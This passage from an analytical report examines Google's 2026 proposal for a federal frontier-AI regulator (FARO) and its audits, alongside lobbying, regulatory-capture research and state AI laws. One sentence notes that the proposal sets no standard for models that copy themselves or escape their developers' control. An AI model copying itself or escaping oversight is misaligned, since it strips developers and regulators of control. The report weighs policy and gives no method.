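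A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. To decide which models count, Google would start with a training threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, the figure in Biden's rescinded order. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 FLOPs a second, would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

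Google regards this figure as a placeholder, because the amount of computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A huge model that only forecasts the weather could exceed the threshold and pose little risk, while a smaller model with well-chosen training data might be very good at breaking into computers. FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology would "promptly" replace the threshold with a test of whether a model can meaningfully facilitate cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

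For a developer, the first version of the system would work roughly as follows.

1. *Publish a safety framework.* The developer sets levels of risk and the safeguards that each level requires. It also explains how it will protect unreleased model weights and respond to serious incidents.
2. *Attest before release.* Before it releases a materially new frontier model, the developer tells FARO that it has followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing.
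3. *Give the government early access.* This applies if the model advances the state of the art in a field that is sensitive for national security.
4. *Undergo an annual audit.* An independent auditor checks whether the developer kept to its framework. The developer can respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalises the report, which then goes to FARO in confidence.

At first, the audits would be procedural, checking only whether a developer had done what it promised. A developer that promised to run ten tests for biological risk and ran all ten would pass, even if the tests were too easy to reveal anything. Google wants "substantive" audits of the models themselves to follow once FARO has adopted proper benchmarks, but gives no date. Until then, FARO would have few ways of its own to check a model before release. The only step required before every launch would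 be the developer's own attestation, and the annual audit might come months later, although Google says FARO could "verify" safety practices before a launch.

Google would keep the whole report confidential. There is good reason to withhold details of how to get past a model's safeguards, since attackers could use them. But FARO could publish whether a company passed and which promises it broke without revealing any technical weakness, and Google does not propose this. Google also specifies no penalties and doesn't say whether FARO could block a release.

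### What changed from 2023

The largest addition is oversight of the model itself, which Google raised in May 2023 but left out of the agenda that November. FARO would address much of the objection that rules for applications come too late if a model is dangerous as soon as training ends. The 2026 paper also mentions weapons and cyberattacks, which the agenda did not. It sets no standard for models that copy themselves or escape their developers' control, although the G7 code mentioned self-copying in 2023.

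Google's 2023 agenda proposed training for people who lose their jobs, but no income support. In 2026 Google accepts that the government may need to strengthen unemployment insurance and broaden wage insurance if there is evidence of rising unemployment linked to AI. Wage insurance typically makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. These changes would do little for graduates who never get a first job, because unemployment insurance in the United States generally depends on past earnings.

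Google is milder on state law than it was in March 2025. It says it has supported state bills requiring safety frameworks and incident reports, and that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. More importantly, it now describes a federal system that could replace the state rules.

Google has kept much of its 2023 position. It still wants regulators to look at what AI produces rather than at the science behind it, and still defends training on public web data as fair use, with an opt-out for website owners. It calls missing out on AI's benefits "the greatest risk of all". It asks for less on privacy than it did in the agenda, which recommended privacy by design. The 2026 paper calls for a shift to "privacy by innovation", in which companies compete to offer better protection. Such competition works when customers can compare products, but few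 people can tell how a company handles their data after collecting it.

### Voluntary commitments and the auditor deadline

Congress had not created a FARO by December 2026, but Google had agreed to something similar to part of it. On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter described that November in *What's In A Name?*. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

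Two weeks later, on 12 October, Porat said at Fortune's Most Powerful Women Summit that people would not get the chance to capture the upside unless they "collectively fortify the downside risk", according to Brady (2026), in *Alphabet's Ruth Porat brings a pragmatic optimism to the AI race*. She also rejected a prediction by Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, that cheap Chinese models would destroy much of the capital the United States was putting into AI. She called it "illogical" to think that a company with more demand than capacity could not earn a return, as Lake (2026) reports in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*. But strong demand at today's prices does not answer Wood's point that Chinese competition would push prices down.

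On 3 December the White House said that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors who start before then may have little to measure Google against except its own procedures, much as they would in the first stage of FARO.

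## Whether the agenda serves light-touch regulation

A company can weaken regulation without opposing it by persuading governments to concentrate on adoption, supplying the experts who advise them, and offering its own procedures as the standard. The resulting rules may then require little more of the company than it was already doing. Google can be accused of this because its agenda accepted regulation in principle but recommended existing law, rules for particular applications, and compliance through technical standards, which are the main features of a light-touch system.

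Critics call the result regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a good rule that a company lobbied for is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that politicians devised without industry influence.

### How companies influence AI rules

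Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, soon after Google published its agenda. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and the management of information in nine. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation or none at all. The sample was small and not random, and the counts measure what experts believed, not how often a company changed a law. Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured.

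Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. The experts' examples included companies that pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models, presented safety as being in conflict with innovation, or warned that regulation would let China win. Google's November 2023 paper and Walker's 2024 principles fit the first example. Porat's later remarks about China and "sand in the gears" resemble the other two, but the experts gave their interviews a year before she made them.

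An argument that sets the agenda can still be right, and rules for particular uses of AI make good sense for lending or cancer screening. The danger is that policymakers will stop considering other approaches. An official who read only the November paper would not have learned that six months earlier Google had suggested extra oversight for the largest or most capable models.

Industry expertise is harder for governments to do without, because many of the people who understand how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Wei and colleagues accept that this makes some industry participation desirable. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the companies supplying the expertise have their own interests. They also choose what to disclose, and several of Wei's interviewees complained that developers withheld information about their models and training data.

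Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* cites the case of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left Google after a dispute over whether it would clear a paper on the risks of large language models. Google also funds outside research, including through its Digital Futures Project. Such funding can have an effect without changing anyone's opinion. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them.

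Some evidence counts against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles. About half of the business comments cited the company's own material, but businesses did not differ reliably from other groups in this respect.

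Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture. But their study measures citations, and a company that can meet officials in private has less need to cite evidence in public. The researchers note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media, and that AI companies call for evidence-based policy while supplying less evidence than most other commenters. Google's agenda has a similar weakness, since it supported its claim about small businesses with a marketing company's survey.

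The third route is to write the standard. The same former staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. FARO's first stage would work in much the same way, since each developer would write the safety framework that its auditor checked. Similarly, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act gives unusual weight to self-regulation and leaves companies considerable discretion in interpreting their duties.

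In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) call capture an emergency. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles published around the time of the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common categories were framing public debate and evading the law or interpreting it contentiously. "Regulation stifles innovation" was among the most common justifications.

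These numbers describe news coverage of a few political events. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their method also lets them classify an argument about innovation as part of a pattern of capture without establishing whether the argument is true in that case. The study is therefore useful as a catalogue of tactics but weak evidence that any particular Google proposal is harmful.

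### What Google stands to gain

Google would benefit commercially from many of the agenda's requests. So would other people, as the table shows for four of them.

| Request | Google's interest | Others who could benefit | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright exceptions for AI training | Training material without licence fees | Small developers that cannot afford licences | Writers, artists and publishers |
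| "Cloud-first" procurement | More government customers for Google Cloud | Agencies with outdated computer systems | Agencies that come to depend on one supplier |
| Free movement of data across borders | Freedom to process data wherever it has capacity | Small firms that sell abroad | People whose data moves to a country with weaker privacy law |
| The same standard for AI and non-AI systems | Easier approval of AI products | Patients and customers, if AI makes fewer mistakes | People harmed by failures that older tests do not look for |

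Google Cloud has become especially important to Alphabet. Its revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Cloud brought in about a quarter of Alphabet's revenue and accounted for roughly three-fifths of its revenue growth.

A shared interest is a reason to check a proposal more carefully, but it does not show that the proposal is bad. Suppose copyright law required every developer to buy a $500 million licence before training a model. That would equal about 0.25% of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026, but a start-up with $50 million could not afford it. The exception Google wants would save it money and also help potential rivals. Whether the exception is good policy depends on what authors would lose and whether they could opt out effectively, not on Google's motives.

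In its comments on the AI Action Plan, Google asked agencies to buy AI from several vendors and make the systems work together. This would help Google win customers from Microsoft, whose software many agencies already use, but it would also make it easier for those agencies to leave Google later.

### Lobbying and positions on particular laws

Google's US lobbying arm reported spending $3.35 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 and $2.86 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to filings reproduced by Quiver Quantitative (2026). It lobbied on subjects including generative AI and copyright, privacy and online advertising. The late 2025 filing also listed workforce development, another part of the agenda. The lists do not show which side Google took.

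Other companies also spend heavily on lobbying. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) put spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $41.8 million for the first half of 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm.

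These amounts are a poor measure of influence. At its third-quarter pace, Alphabet takes in $2.86 million about every three minutes, so cost hardly limits its lobbying. The US totals also exclude most of the activities in dispute, such as published policy papers, conference speeches and research grants.

Wei and colleagues cite a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. They also cite the group's reports as evidence that companies fought against regulating general-purpose models in the AI Act. One of their interviewees feared rules that would shift the burden from the developers of such models to deployers. Google's principle of assigning responsibility according to who has control could have that effect if regulators underestimated how much a developer controls.

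The companies did not get everything they wanted, because the final act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The dispute then moved to the code of practice that explains how to comply. Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts became weaker until protections for human rights were optional. Google signed the code in 2025, although Walker complained that parts of it could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign. Google's signature shows that it would accept some rules for models, but it does not show that those rules were strict.

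Google's record in California is also mixed. It opposed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. His objection resembles Google's argument for regulating applications. But other AI companies and several Californian members of Congress also opposed the bill, and the veto does not show who persuaded Newsom.

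In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, but Google did not. Google later said it had supported state bills with these two requirements, which counts against the claim that it resists all state regulation. But supporting them required fairly little change from Google, because it had published its own safety framework in 2024. A better test would be whether it backs a state law requiring something it does not already do.

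### What became of two requests

The outcomes of Google's requests on copyright and federal preemption give some idea of how much influence it has had.

Google's *10 policy gold standards for AI leadership* cites Singapore, Japan and the EU as having suitable copyright exceptions. All three had adopted them by 2021, so the 2023 agenda cannot have caused them. Google asked the White House for such exceptions again in March 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Congress has not created a special exception for AI training, and US developers still rely on fair use, a general doctrine that courts apply case by case.

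In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on whether training was fair use. But one held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the other warned that training could often be unlawful if it damaged the market for authors' work. These decisions favour Google's position, but they came in lawsuits against other companies and are not evidence that Google's agenda worked.

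Preemption of state AI laws has come closer to succeeding through politics. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, although Birhane and colleagues describe this one as a ban on state regulation. Congress had not overridden the state laws by December 2026.

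The order moved federal policy in the direction Google had requested nine months earlier. But OpenAI had submitted similar recommendations on the same day as Google, and the administration already favoured deregulation. Showing that Google caused this shift would require further evidence, such as a draft that officials changed after meeting the company, or testimony from someone involved.

Influence can also show in the laws Congress doesn't pass, though. When Congress does nothing, Google can keep training models under fair use and releasing them without a federal licence. If lobbying helped produce that inaction, there would be little legislation to show it. This argument is hard for critics to make, because Congress often fails to act without anyone's help, and its inaction has also denied Google the federal system it asked for. The companies' standing has suffered as well. *Washington's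 message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and the White House were coming to see AI leaders as a political liability.

Google has a reasonable case for national rules even if it also profits from them. A developer that must organise its safety tests in several incompatible ways will waste effort that could have gone into better testing. But rules can differ without conflicting. If one state allows 15 days to report a serious incident and another allows 72 hours, a developer that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. Google's argument is much stronger where obeying one state's law would mean breaking another's, or where duplication is expensive, than where one state only requires more.

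### Would FARO favour its members?

In early 2024, none of Wei's interviewees thought that companies were trying to capture regulators through the structure of regulatory bodies. Google proposed FARO two years later, which made the question more pressing. The obvious objection to FARO is that a regulator will hesitate to punish the companies that pay for it.

Industry funding alone does not prove this. Company fees provide nearly half the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration, which can still refuse to approve a drug. It matters more whether a company can withhold its fees and who appoints the decision-makers. If Congress required every frontier developer to pay by a fixed formula, Google could not punish FARO by leaving. Google could still have influence through industry seats on the board, or because FARO's staff hoped to work at Google later.

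Auditors present a similar problem, because a strict auditor may lose its contract the following year if the developer chooses and pays it. FARO could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments license competing private regulators, acknowledges that these regulators might help their customers cheat on public goals, and concludes that the government would need enough money to supervise them. FARO would have no competitors, so developers could not choose a more lenient regulator, but its federal supervisor would still need staff who could recognise a poor safety test. Google's case for paying market salaries at FARO therefore applies to the supervising agency too.

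*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) argued that such design choices would decide whether a regulator of this type worked. Google has left several of the most important ones open, including the balance of the board and the penalties. Google is not unusual in this. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and described them as "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

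A later plan strengthens the objection. In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were preparing a standards body on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that this body is also modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. But the companies' plan leaves out the federal supervision.

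Such a body might still be useful, because it could develop shared tests while Congress delays, and a federal regulator could adopt them later. But the body would be a poor substitute for FARO, because nobody outside the industry could correct a standard that was too weak. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the general case against relying on the companies to regulate themselves.

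### The charge that strict rules shut out rivals

Others accuse the large AI companies of wanting too much regulation. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called a plan by Anthropic's Dario Amodei obvious "regulatory capture". Amodei had proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and giving the government power to block training or releases. Sacks objected that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

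The arithmetic behind this is sound. If compliance cost $5 million per model, it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 50% to that of a $10 million one. A threshold can avoid much of the problem by exempting small models. FARO's initial computing threshold would do this, but a small model could meet the capability test that is supposed to replace that threshold. A small company might then bear the compliance cost, but the reason for regulation would also apply to its model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

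Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One thought regulatory barriers were largely irrelevant when a training run already costs a billion dollars. An accusation of regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's interests. A forum post, *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, gives that name to the tactic of warning about capture in order to defeat regulation. Whatever their motives, Sacks could be right about costs and Google could be right about conflicting state laws.

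A rule could deserve both criticisms. If the law required every developer to produce the kind of documentation Google already has, it would do little to make Google's models safer and cost Google almost nothing, while a new competitor would have to build a compliance department. A capability test that exempted harmless models and was hard for Google to pass would avoid both problems.

Sacks was attacking Amodei's plan. The Google executive VandeHei and Allen quote is Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Their article does not mention Porat. The critics who did name her, in Jacobin and DeSmog, objected to her praise of the Trump administration's energy policy. The broader case about capture concerns Google and the industry, and her speeches are at most an example of the arguments it describes.
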